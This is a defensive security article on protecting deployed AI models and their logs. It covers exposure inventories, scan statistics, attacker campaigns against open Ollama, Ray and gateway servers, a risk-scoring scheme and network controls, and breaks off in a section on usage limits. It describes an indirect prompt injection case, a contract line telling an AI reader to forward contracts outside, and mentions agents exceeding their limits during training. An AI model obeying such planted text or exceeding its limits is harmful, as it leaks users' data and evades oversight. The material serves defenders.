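# Securing deployed AI models and their logs: network exposure, serving infrastructure, pre-release testing and log integrity

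## The parts of a deployed model and the guidance that covers them

A deployed AI model is a trained model that runs as a service, receiving requests from people or programs over a network and returning answers. The model server, also called an inference server, loads the model into memory and answers requests. A gateway usually stands in front of it to check identity, limit use and record requests. Databases supply documents, monitoring tools collect measurements, and a log store keeps the record of what happened. Most of these parts are ordinary software with ordinary weaknesses. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the security of AI systems as "closely intertwined" with that of the IT infrastructure on which they run.

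Security engineers sort harm into three kinds. A system loses confidentiality when someone reads data without permission, integrity when someone changes its data or behaviour without permission, and availability when legitimate users cannot use it. Someone who deliberately makes a model answer wrongly has therefore damaged its integrity, even if every file on the disk is intact.

An exposure is a service that outsiders can reach over the network, whether or not it has a known flaw, while a vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker can use. A fully patched model server with a login page on the public internet is an exposure with no known vulnerability, but it becomes urgent once someone publishes a flaw in that version. A seriously flawed server that accepts connections only from its own machine is vulnerable but not exposed. Outsiders cannot reach it, though an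 intruder who already has access to the machine can.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a sales clerk types into a company's internal assistant: find our contract with this customer and email them the renewal date.

The request first crosses the network, where encryption in transit, usually TLS, stops anyone along the way from reading it or changing it unnoticed. This protection stops at the machine where the encrypted connection ends. If that is the gateway and nobody has set up encryption behind it, the request goes on to the model server as readable text.

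The gateway checks each request in two ways. Authentication establishes who is asking, using a login token or an API key (a long secret string that identifies a program or account). Authorisation decides what that identity may do, such as which models it may use and how many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) it may use each day. A thief with a stolen key passes authentication, so authorisation determines how much damage the thief can do. The gateway is also a target because it holds keys to the services behind it, and one break-in can expose them all. An attacker who can edit its settings can remove the limits or send requests to a different model.

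The model server holds the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, runs the OWASP AI Exchange, a reference site on AI threats. The site's *AI Security Overview* distinguishes two ways to steal weights. An intruder can copy the file from the server, or a customer can send many queries and use the answers to build an imitation without breaking in. Weights that anyone can download are not secret, but their integrity still matters, because anyone who replaces the file changes every later answer. The server also controls expensive processors, and a stranger who can send it requests can use them at the owner's expense. It handles every prompt in clear text because the model needs unencrypted input.

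In the clerk's case, the model's first output is a search query. The software around the model runs that query against a retrieval database, which stores company documents together with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage and let the database find text close in meaning to the query. An attacker may want to steal the contracts, but altering them can be worse, because the model uses whatever the database returns to write its answer. If the database checks only that the assistant may read contracts, and not whether this clerk may, every user of the assistant gets the assistant's access.

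The next step is sending the email, which a model cannot do itself. It produces text that names a tool and fills in the details, and other software makes the call with its own credentials. Suppose the customer had planted a line in the contract telling any AI reader to forward other contracts to an outside address. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection. The OWASP AI Exchange gives three conditions for a leak by this route: attacker-controlled text reaches the model, the model or its tools can reach sensitive data, and something can send data out. The clerk's assistant meets all three in ordinary use. The resulting advice is to build access control into the architecture and never rely on instructions in the prompt to enforce it.

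The response then goes back to the clerk. If the web page displays it without cleaning, any script inside it can run in the clerk's browser. The system also keeps two kinds of records. Telemetry is the stream of measurements a running system sends out, such as load, errors and token counts. The audit log records who did what and when, so that someone can reconstruct events later. A log that keeps content, meaning the text of prompts and responses, holds everything users typed, including the passwords that some of them paste in. A log of metadata alone (time, user, model version) does less harm if stolen but is less useful in an investigation. An attacker may want to read the log, or to edit it after a break-in, since deleting one night's entries can hide the intrusion.

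The operator's share of these risks depends on who runs the model. A company that runs open weights on its own machines must itself guard the model file against theft and tampering. If a supplier hosts the model, the company has to examine what the supplier logs, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains on inputs. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that a vendor's "private instance" may have only a private interface, with the model itself running on a shared cluster. It rates self-hosting as the safer choice for data whose loss a company cannot accept, but concedes that the vendor may protect its environment better than the customer can protect its own. That concession matters because, although self-hosting means one fewer party sees the prompts, it makes whoever set up the server responsible for patching, network rules and logs.

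### Which documents bind anyone

Very little of this guidance is law. The nearest thing to a common base is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. It is a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, in 20 families. Each family has a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, AU for audit and accountability, SC for system and communications protection, and CA for assessment, authorisation and monitoring. Some controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which events to record under AU-02, event logging. Many also have enhancements, numbered in brackets, that make them stricter. Federal information security law requires US federal agencies to work from the catalogue. An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact according to the harm a breach would do, then starts from the matching baseline,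 a subset of the controls, and adjusts it. Other organisations adopt the catalogue by choice or because a contract requires it.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile works at a higher level. Its parent, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, describes outcomes under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and leaves the means open. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, add AI-specific priorities to those outcomes. NIST published the preliminary draft as NIST IR 8596 on 16 December 2025, closed comments on 30 January 2026, and held three online working sessions on it in April and May. *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The December 2025 text is not binding, and its stage comes before an initial public draft. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *NIST Releases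 Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* nevertheless expect that regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark of reasonable care. That is a forecast about an unfinished text, but a prudent company that ignored the draft would want to be able to explain why.

Guidance becomes an obligation more directly when it comes from a supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) issued a framework for its bank examiners with sections on cybersecurity, testing, and documentation and auditability. Banks will encounter it as questions during an examination. The EU AI Act is law, and its requirements for high-risk systems include logging.

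The US National Security Agency (NSA) has led a separate line of advice. In April 2024 it published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, for organisations that run models built by others. A companion on data security followed in May 2025. Both are advisory. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the newest joint text, a set of ten voluntary practices from October 2026. These are for developers whose agents exceed their limits during training and evaluation, not for operators of deployed models.

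### NIST's control overlays

SP 800-53 applies to a model server as it does to any other server, but it does not explain what least privilege should mean for a model or a training pipeline. To address this, NIST writes overlays, which select controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue and modify and explain them for one kind of technology. NIST says that the AI overlays are optional and that organisations may adopt whichever suggestions fit.

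NIST's control overlays for AI are behind schedule. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts machine failures or scores job applicants. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned five volumes under the number IR 8605, promised public drafts of the introduction and the predictive volume by the third fiscal quarter (April to June 2026), and set 2027 for the final versions, "pending available resources". As of 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists the concept paper and the outline but nothing later, and no overlay has reached a full public draft.

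The page's title uses the project's new name, COSIS. Until October 2026 the project was called COSAiS, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The change follows an executive order of 29 September that told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order doesn't change the range of technologies covered by federal law. Older documents keep their titles, so searches for this guidance need to include both names.

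The outline is still useful as an example of how to choose controls. NIST starts from a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, matches each attack to controls in the catalogue, sets aside the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailors the rest. Its sample entry for AC-06, least privilege, extends the rule from people to "users, services, models, and pipelines", each with the minimum rights for its task. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy on 9 November, with an index of attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

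The outline is of limited use to a chatbot operator. Generative AI has its own volume, IR 8605B, which comes later in the series, and the outline's examples concern maintenance schedules and recruitment. NIST also assumes that the organisation has a security programme and has put the moderate baseline in place, an assumption it says it will revisit. That is reasonable for a federal agency, but a start-up with one rented graphics server may have none of the baseline controls that the overlay builds on.

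### OWASP's lists and its verification standard

OWASP's Top 10 lists are the guidance developers are most likely to have seen. The oldest of the AI lists, a 2023 draft for machine learning, covers attacks on classifiers and other predictive models, such as doctored inputs and poisoned training data. The list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) is now in its third version, published on 4 August 2026. A companion list covers agentic applications, in which the model takes actions. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, top tens are meant to raise awareness, and the LLM list is deliberately incomplete.

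For the 2026 edition of its top 10 risks for LLM applications, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection stayed first, although a ranking by incident counts alone would have left it out of the ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the threat were smaller than practitioners believe. Sensitive information disclosure, in second place, has stronger support because opinion and incidents match closely. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth to third. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks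 for LLM applications*, the remaining risks, from fourth to tenth, are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. Unbounded consumption, up from tenth to sixth, covers runaway bills, denial of service and the copying of a model through mass queries.

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* (AISVS) tells auditors what to check, which a ranked list of dangers does not. Version 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. Requirement C9.4.3, for example, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can check this quickly, but such wording leaves a lot open, and an organisation that defined its schedule as once every five years would pass.

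Each AISVS requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is the baseline for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that are in production, serve customers or process personal data, and OWASP recommends it as the minimum for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other targets that attract skilled attackers. OWASP leaves governance and risk assessment to other frameworks and recommends no products. AISVS is voluntary, but OWASP suggests citing its requirements when evaluating vendors, and a buyer can make them binding on a vendor by writing them into the contract. The contract should name the version, because OWASP is already preparing 1.01 and the numbering can change.

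The table below matches each part of the clerk's request with AISVS chapters, entries from the 2026 LLM list, and controls that NIST proposes in its outline.

| Part | SP 800-53 controls | AISVS 1.0 chapters | LLM Top 10 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | AC-03 access enforcement; SC-05 denial-of-service protection | 2 input validation; 5 access control and identity | Unbounded consumption |
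| Model server | CM-06 configuration settings; RA-05 vulnerability scanning; SI-07 integrity | 3 model lifecycle; 4 infrastructure and deployment; 6 supply chain | Supply chain risks; data and model poisoning |
| Retrieval database | AC-03 access enforcement; SC-28 protection of stored information | 8 memory, embeddings and vector databases | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Tools | AC-06 least privilege; SC-07(10) prevent exfiltration | 9 orchestration and agents; 10 Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect tools) | Excessive agency |
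| Response | SI-15 output filtering | 7 model behaviour and output control | Improper output handling; sensitive information disclosure |
| Telemetry and logs | AU-02 event logging; AU-06 audit review; SI-04 system monitoring | 12 monitoring, logging and anomaly detection | None |

The empty cell in the last row means that a team working only from the Top 10 can cover all ten entries without considering the log store. NIST's log-management guide, SP 800-92, dates from 2006. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency may update or supplement it to cover telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence from AI systems.

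The overlay outline is also thin on log integrity. Its audit controls cover recording and reviewing events, but they do not include AU-09, which protects the records themselves against alteration and deletion. AU-09 was presumably left out because the moderate baseline already contains it. But NIST reserves the cryptographic version, AU-09(03), for the high baseline, so an operator who followed the outline as it stands would rely mainly on limiting who can access the logs to protect their integrity.

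## Finding exposed servers and deciding which to close first

An operator can apply these controls only to servers it knows about, and AI services are easy to lose track of. In *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026), Zakir Durumeric, chief executive of the internet-scanning company Censys, says companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees began building AI applications. New products also spread fast. OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI agent that users connect to their own accounts, first included a control panel in its release of 5 January 2026. Censys found two of these panels on the public internet six days later and 85,478 by 7 April, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*.

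Many owners don't know that their server is public. Ollama, a free program that runs open-weight models on one's own hardware, has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts requests only from its own machine, but *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the official container recipe and many tutorials open it to the network. Anyone can then use it unless a firewall blocks access. The security company Intruder found workflow and agent tools on the open internet whose users clearly thought they were internal (*We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services*, The Hacker News, 2026).

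### Building the inventory

The cloud provider's records are the easiest place to start. Someone with read access to every account can list the virtual machines, containers, managed model endpoints, public addresses and load balancers in every region, along with any firewall rule that admits the whole internet. A search limited to machines with graphics processors would miss gateways, agents and databases that run without them. Searching by software image also helps, because Amazon, Google and DigitalOcean all offer quick ways to deploy Ollama, and the resulting servers may have names that don't identify them. Wiz, a cloud security company, says in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that 90% of cloud environments run some self-hosted AI software, so a large company that finds none has reason to doubt its search.

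Cloud records don't cover a workstation under a desk or a server that an employee rented on a personal card. *Silent Brothers*, a study of Ollama servers by SentinelLABS and Censys, found 56% of them on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. For a company's own offices and data centres, the next step is to scan its address ranges from outside. The scan has to use a connection with no special access through the company's firewall, since a scan from an office desk shows only what staff can reach. It should also cover every port, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections. Censys's *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted Ollama servers on one day in September 2025 and found that more than a quarter were not on the program's usual port.

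How often to scan depends on how long servers stay up. Xu and colleagues probed the whole IPv4 internet for Ollama every day for a year, and found that the median address was active on five days and that 26.4% of addresses appeared on only one. A weekly scan has a one-in-seven chance of catching a server that is up for a single day, and a monthly scan about one in thirty. Daily scans are better, but an alert that fires when someone creates a public address or opens a firewall rule is better still, because it doesn't depend on timing. Cloud addresses also pass from customer to customer, so the company should update its list of targets before each scan, or it may probe a stranger's machine.

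For each service that answers, the scan should record the port, the software, and whether it lists its models or tools without a login. Read-only requests are enough for this. *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that when Censys surveyed servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, it collected the tools' names and descriptions without running any of them. A company should be just as careful with its own servers, because a test call to an unfamiliar tool might delete something.

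An address scan can miss a service that responds only to requests using its domain name, such as one of several websites sharing an address. Domain records and certificates can reveal some of these names, which makes them a useful supplement to a scan but not a replacement. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public certificate transparency logs, which anyone can search for a company's domain names. Intruder used the logs to gather just over two million hosts, on which it found a million exposed services. The method works poorly for a model server that people reach by its IP address alone. Xu and colleagues found a reverse DNS record, which gives the name belonging to an address, for 43% of the Ollama addresses they had seen, and completed an encrypted handshake on the standard web port with only 14%. They made these checks once, after the year was over, when many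 short-lived servers had gone, so the checks would probably have done better on live machines.

None of these steps finds employees who send company data to an outside model supplier, because nothing on the company's side accepts a connection. To find them, finance staff can search card statements and expense claims for payments to model suppliers and for rented graphics processors, and network staff can search DNS and proxy records for connections to suppliers' addresses. Downloads of many gigabytes from a model library suggest that someone is setting up a server. The same records can show signs of abuse, such as a machine contacting a cryptocurrency mining pool or a supplier's bill rising when nobody is at work. Ollama can also pass requests on to models hosted in the cloud, so an open server on a cheap machine may also be adding cloud charges. Traffic records show where data went but seldom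 what it was, and they miss phones and home connections.

The last step is to give every service a named owner, a person or team with the authority to change it or switch it off. Wiz recommends treating each AI tool as production infrastructure with an owner, monitoring and a security review. A useful entry also records what the service is for, what data and credentials it holds, which tools it can call, and when someone last checked it. Supporting services such as GPU dashboards and log databases need their own entries. Outsiders often cannot tell whom to warn about a server, and SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of 19% of the hosts it saw. If nobody inside the company claims a service by a set date, the security team should take it off the network and keep a copy of its disk, because an unclaimed server is unlikely to get updates. Xu and colleagues found that at most 2.9%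 of the exposed Ollama servers that already lacked one of five security fixes had been upgraded at the same address by the end of the year.

### Why the published counts differ

Published totals of exposed AI servers seem to contradict each other. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a recent count by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and an HTTP authentication gate on only about 2% of them. The table lists this count with the other main ones.

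| Who counted | What | When and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, reported by Help Net Security | 44 AI-related products | October 2025 and July 2026, public IPv4 addresses | 164,088, then 267,915 addresses |
| SentinelLABS with Censys | Ollama | Running total over 293 days | 175,108 hosts |
| Xu and colleagues | Ollama on its usual port | Daily scans, February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 addresses in all; 13,254 on an average day |
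| Censys | Ollama on any port | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 hosts; about 10,600 without likely decoys |
| Mysterium VPN, reported by Paganini | AI endpoints | Published September 2026 | 36,769 endpoints |

The Ollama figures differ mostly because some are snapshots and others are running totals. Xu and colleagues collected 152,137 addresses over the year, but on an average day only 13,254 were live, and about 6% of the population changed daily. A running total also counts some machines more than once, because a home router or cloud server can change its address. SentinelLABS found the same pattern. Of its 175,108 hosts, 36% appeared exactly once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times produced nearly 76% of all observations. An attacker looking for a server to use next week would care far more about those roughly 23,000 persistent hosts than about the total.

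The Censys figures for 2025 and 2026 cover a much wider range of software. n8n, which automates workflows and can connect AI agents to other services, accounts for 113,926 of the 267,915 addresses, and OpenClaw panels account for more than 54,000. So well over half of the "AI infrastructure" in that count is software that connects models to other things. The total rose by 103,827, or 63%, and OpenClaw, which had no control panel in October 2025, accounts for more than half of that increase. I would be cautious about projecting this growth forward, because there were 85,478 OpenClaw panels in April and the number had already fallen by July.

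Censys has also revised its own numbers. A preview from Censys (2026) gave more than 294,000 addresses running 43 tools, up from about 183,000. In the final report, both counts are roughly a tenth lower, at 267,915 and 164,088, but the growth rate is similar (61% in the preview, 63% in the report).

Decoys also inflate the counts. Security researchers run honeypots, fake servers that record what attackers do, and a good one returns the response a scanner looks for. In the September 2025 snapshot, over half of the 21,100 Ollama hosts were in one Amazon network, and more than 70% of the hosts there ran 49 or more services. At Hetzner, the next largest provider, no host ran more than 26. Censys excluded every host with over 45 services, which halved the total. The cut-off is a guess, but a reasonable one, because few real owners run dozens of unrelated services on one machine.

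A server on one of these lists may still be safe. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release* (Hinton, 2026) repeats Censys's caution that exposure alone doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised. Mysterium's 2% may also undercount protected services. It covers HTTP authentication, which refuses a request before the application handles it, but many products show their own login page instead, so the remaining 98% may include services that ask for a password. Direct tests give lower figures for open access. Censys asked the 10,600 Ollama hosts left in its snapshot two harmless questions, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Intruder sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers, and 31% answered. Some of the servers that didn't answer were perhaps too slow or had no working model, and an outsider could still have deleted files on them.

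SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertise tool calling, but the share that could act on anything is lower, by an unknown amount. The figure comes from a list of supported operations that each server returns. In Ollama, that list shows only that the model can write a tool request in the right format. Other software has to carry out the request, and the list doesn't show whether any such software is connected. Figures for MCP servers are firmer because those servers run the tools they list. Censys counted more than 21,000 reachable MCP services in early May 2026, of which roughly 90 offered a tool for running commands, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026).

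Nearly all of these counts come from companies that benefit from large totals. Censys sells tools for managing exposure, SentinelLABS belongs to the security vendor SentinelOne, Intruder sells scanning, and Mysterium sells a VPN. The study by Xu and colleagues is a useful check because it comes from a university, and its daily average of 13,254 falls between Censys's one-day figures with and without decoys. There is good evidence that tens of thousands of Ollama servers were reachable over a year, and something over ten thousand on a given day.

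### What attackers do with the servers they find

Computing power is the simplest thing to steal. An attacker who can run programs on a machine can mine cryptocurrency on it while the owner pays for the electricity and processor time. The best-known case involves Ray, an open-source program that spreads computing work across many machines. Ray's job interface is designed to run the work it receives, and Anyscale, the company behind Ray, says operators must keep it on a closed network. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which attackers mined cryptocurrency on internet-facing Ray clusters and took passwords and cloud keys from them. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, which used hijacked clusters to find and take over more. Because Anyscale disputed that the interface was a flaw, a company that relied on vulnerability scanners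 could miss an open cluster that a list of services reachable from outside would have shown.

Cybernews researchers found 98 installations of Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, with no authentication. According to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers*, attackers had already compromised 45, another 33 had configuration conflicts and system errors, and 11 were working normally. At least 46% were therefore compromised, or 80% if the 33 faulty servers were too. The sample is small and covers one product, but it gives some support to Wiz's rule that defenders should treat "unauthenticated on the internet" as "compromised". More than 2,000 other servers let anyone register an account, which is hardly better than having no login.

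Attackers also steal the use of the model itself, a practice known as LLMjacking. The security company Pillar ran honeypots that recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) links them to a commercial operation that finds open endpoints, checks that they work and sells access to them. Its marketplace offered more than 30 model suppliers at 40–60% below the normal price, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Because access can be resold, a small operator's server can be valuable to a reseller even if it is too modest to interest any single attacker.

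Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who used exposed AI endpoints to run autonomous hacking agents against live third-party targets. The endpoint's owner would pay for the attack and might appear in the victim's records as its source.

Stolen credentials are often worth more than the machine they were stored on. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 internet-facing gateways running LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, accepted the example administrator key, which exposed the supplier keys stored there, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). The NadMesh botnet, which appeared in July 2026, finds AI services through a search engine for internet-connected devices and collects cloud keys from the machines it takes over. Its operator's control panel lists 3,811 unique Amazon keys, but that count may be unreliable because other figures on the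 panel contradict each other. XLab, the research group that named the botnet, measured its traffic from outside and found that most exploit attempts target ordinary software, with 30% aimed at Docker, 22% at Jenkins, a tool for building software, and less than 1% at MCP tools. An inventory entry should therefore cover everything that runs on the machine, because an attacker may reach the model server's keys through other software there.

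In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack warns that anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can delete its models or create new ones with instructions of their choosing. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days from June to September 2026 and recorded 29 attempts to create a model under the name of a genuine one. Another 27 requests planted a demand for a Bitcoin donation in a model's instructions. On a real server, the owner's users would have received the altered answers.

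### How soon and how often

Elzer and colleagues logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, or close to 870 per decoy per day. Most were reconnaissance. About 79% asked only which software or models the server had, and the most common prompts were small sums and requests to repeat a word, which are simple ways to check that a model works. About 1.4% of interactions (3,983) tried to download, create, upload or delete a model. A few addresses sent a large share of the requests. The median address sent two or three requests to a decoy, while one sent 63,690.

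The same problem affects a widely quoted figure from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions on Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days, testing more than 73 model endpoints with harmless questions. GreyNoise judges that this was a professional building a list of targets, because both addresses had a long record of exploiting other software. It attributes a separate campaign in the same data, which tried to make servers connect to outside addresses, to people who were probably security researchers. The "attack sessions" therefore include reconnaissance and probable research. Session counts from different studies can't be meaningfully ranked because they depend on how many honeypots each team ran, how it defined a session, and whether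 one persistent machine happened to target them.

The evidence on speed is less exact, but it suggests that attacks start quickly. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* says that its decoy AI services came under attack "almost immediately", and that attackers tried some newly published flaws within a day. Pillar's researchers saw attempts begin within hours of an endpoint appearing in the results of Shodan or Censys, the public search engines for internet-connected machines. A server can be switched on some time before it is listed, but an operator shouldn't rely on that delay. A daily scan will often find a new server after strangers have, so it limits how long an exposure lasts but can't replace a safe default at set-up.

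### Ranking five services

A first inventory usually turns up more than a team can fix in a day. The team can rank the findings by who can reach the service, what login it requires, what data it holds, and what it can do. The scale below is one simple way to score these factors.

| Score | Reachability | Weakness of login | Data held | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its own machine only | Individual logins with a second factor | Nothing private | Returns text only |
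| 1 | Company network | One shared secret key | Internal, low harm | Reads from other systems |
| 2 | Internet, from listed addresses only | Published example key, or open sign-up | Personal or confidential | Writes, sends or spends |
| 3 | Whole internet | None | Credentials for other systems | Runs commands |

The priority is then

reachability × (1 + weakness of login) × (1 + data held + ability to act).

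Reachability multiplies the rest of the score because an outsider can't attack a service directly without reaching it. The first bracket includes a 1 because even a strong login can fail, and the second includes a 1 because every server has some computing power to steal. Here are five invented services, scored in that order.

| Service | Scores | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Operations assistant: no login, reads support tickets, runs commands on a build machine | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 72 |
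| Gateway that accepts the example administrator key and holds supplier keys | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 54 |
| Contract search on the company network, no login | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 16 |
| Staff records assistant on the internet, individual logins with a second factor, can update records | 3, 0, 2, 2 | 15 |
| Demonstration chatbot: no login, public model, text only | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 12 |

The operations assistant and the demonstration chatbot may run the same model on the same software, and a scan would show both as open servers. A stranger who sends prompts to the chatbot gets text back and uses up processor time, so the loss is limited to roughly the cost of the hardware. Prompts sent to the operations assistant can make the software around the model run commands with the company's own permissions, which puts everything the build machine can reach at risk. Refusals by the model are weak protection, for the reasons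 that apply to prompt injection. Attackers already look for this opening. Some visitors to the honeypots of Elzer and colleagues offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently to see whether it would act as an agent. SentinelLABS rates tool use combined with poor authentication and network exposure as the most severe risk in its data.

Scores should reflect everything the machine holds, including files that the application never opens. Suppose the chatbot's developer left a cloud key in a file on the same machine. The chatbot never uses the key, but an intruder who gets onto the machine can take it, as NadMesh does. The chatbot's data score then rises from 0 to 3 and its priority from 12 to 48, close behind the gateway.

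The scores are rough and multiplying them has no deep justification, so the difference between 16 and 15 means little. Adding the four scores instead gives 11, 10, 7, 7 and 6, which leaves the top two and the bottom one in the same places. The formula leaves out known software flaws. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the version a service runs, that service goes to the top of the list whatever its score.

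The team can also use the scores to choose a fix. Individual logins with a second factor would cut the operations assistant's score from 72 to 18, moving it onto the company network would cut it to 24, and doing both would cut it to 6. The order of work should depend on effort as well as rank. The chatbot ranks last, but switching it off takes a minute, so if nobody needs it, the team can do that right away. Before shutting down any server that was open without a login, the team should copy its logs and replace the keys stored on it, since someone may already have them. After the shutdown, it should repeat the scan from outside, because a closed firewall rule in the console doesn't prove that the port has stopped answering.

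## Restricting network access to the model and its supporting services

An inventory shows which ports accept connections from outside. To keep them closed, the operator also has to know why they were open, because a port opened by a default setting will open again at the next installation.

### How a server becomes public

A server program accepts connections on a port at a network address called its bind address. Ollama defaults to port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which can be reached only from the same machine. If someone changes the bind address to 0.0.0.0, Ollama listens on every address the machine has, including any public one. SentinelLABS points out that this single change is enough to put Ollama on the internet. People often make it for a harmless reason, such as letting a colleague use the model.

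Binding a server to the loopback address does not protect it from DNS rebinding. In this attack, an attacker points a malicious web page's domain name to 127.0.0.1 after the browser has loaded the page, and the browser then sends the page's requests to whatever is listening on the user's machine. The firewall does not stop these requests because they start on the inside, so the server has to reject requests whose headers name an unfamiliar host. OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, which groups the techniques behind the AISVS requirements, includes this check for MCP servers.

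Operators make a different mistake with containers. A container packages a program with its own file system and network, including its own loopback address. Even the host machine cannot reach a server that listens on 127.0.0.1 inside a container, so container recipes use 0.0.0.0. This does no harm until the operator publishes the port, which means forwarding a port on the host to the one in the container. Docker, the most common container program, publishes on all of the host's addresses unless the command names one. On Linux it also writes its own firewall rules, which take effect before those of ufw, the usual firewall tool on Ubuntu. Port 11434 can therefore be open to the internet even if the operator has a ufw rule to block it.

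A cloud provider's firewall runs outside the machine, so Docker can't bypass it. On Amazon's cloud, a new security group allows no inbound traffic. Exposure usually begins when a connection fails during set-up and someone adds a rule allowing traffic from 0.0.0.0/0, which means every IPv4 address, then leaves it in place once the connection works. The equivalent IPv6 rule is separate, so deleting one can leave the other in force.

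Some software, such as Ray, has no login because its developers expect it to run on a closed network. Several vector databases and most programs that export machine statistics also have no login by default.

A port is reachable from the internet only if the program listens on a non-loopback address, the container (if there is one) publishes the port, the firewall allows the traffic, and the internet has a route to the machine. Changing any one of these closes the port to the internet, but changing two is safer because an update or a colleague's mistake can undo either change.

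### The controls in order

The first control is to give the model server and its databases private addresses, which the internet can't route to. GovTech Singapore's *Network Security*, part of a government catalogue of controls, describes the usual layout, which puts internet-facing services in public network segments and sensitive back ends in private segments with controlled outbound access. Anyone scanning the internet then finds only the gateway. Everyone on the company network can still reach the server, including an intruder on an infected laptop. A developer can also publish a private server without touching the firewall by running a tunnelling program, which opens an outbound connection and brings outside requests back through it.

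A default-deny firewall blocks all traffic except what a list allows. For the sales clerk's assistant, the list needs little more than connections from the gateway to the model server and from the assistant's software to the retrieval database. MITRE's *Network Segmentation* (2019), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures, applies such rules to traffic between internal systems as well as traffic from outside. The internal rules limit the damage after a break-in, because an intruder on the dashboard can't connect to the database. They don't prevent misuse of a permitted connection because, as VMware's *Shielding the AI Application Layer* explains, a rule about addresses and ports doesn't verify the identity of either end or check the content of the request.

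The gateway checks users' identities, but this works only if nobody can bypass it, so the model server should accept connections from the gateway alone. RAND's *Access Controls* distinguishes permissions based on a person's role, on attributes of the user or the setting, and on the relationship between a person and a resource. A role-based rule might let the clerk use the sales model, and an attribute-based rule might require a company laptop. Only a relationship-based rule can limit the clerk to contracts with the clerk's own customers. The gateway usually can't enforce that rule because it receives a prompt, not a request for a particular document. The software that queries the database has to pass on the clerk's identity and filter the results. The gateway also doesn't stop a legitimate user from entering a harmful prompt.

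Usage limits restrict how much a thief can do with a stolen login. They should count tokens as well as requests, since one request with a very long document can use more compute than hundreds of short ones. A server that produces 1,000 tokens a second could give a thief 86 million tokens a day, and a daily cap of 200,000 per user would cut that to about 0.2% of the amount. RAND recommends limiting requests from each source over a set period. OWASP's inventory adds separate caps for short bursts and sustained use, and budgets for each agent, because one request to an agent can set off dozens of model and tool calls. A thief with many logins can stay under every individual cap, so the gateway also needs a cap on total use across all logins.

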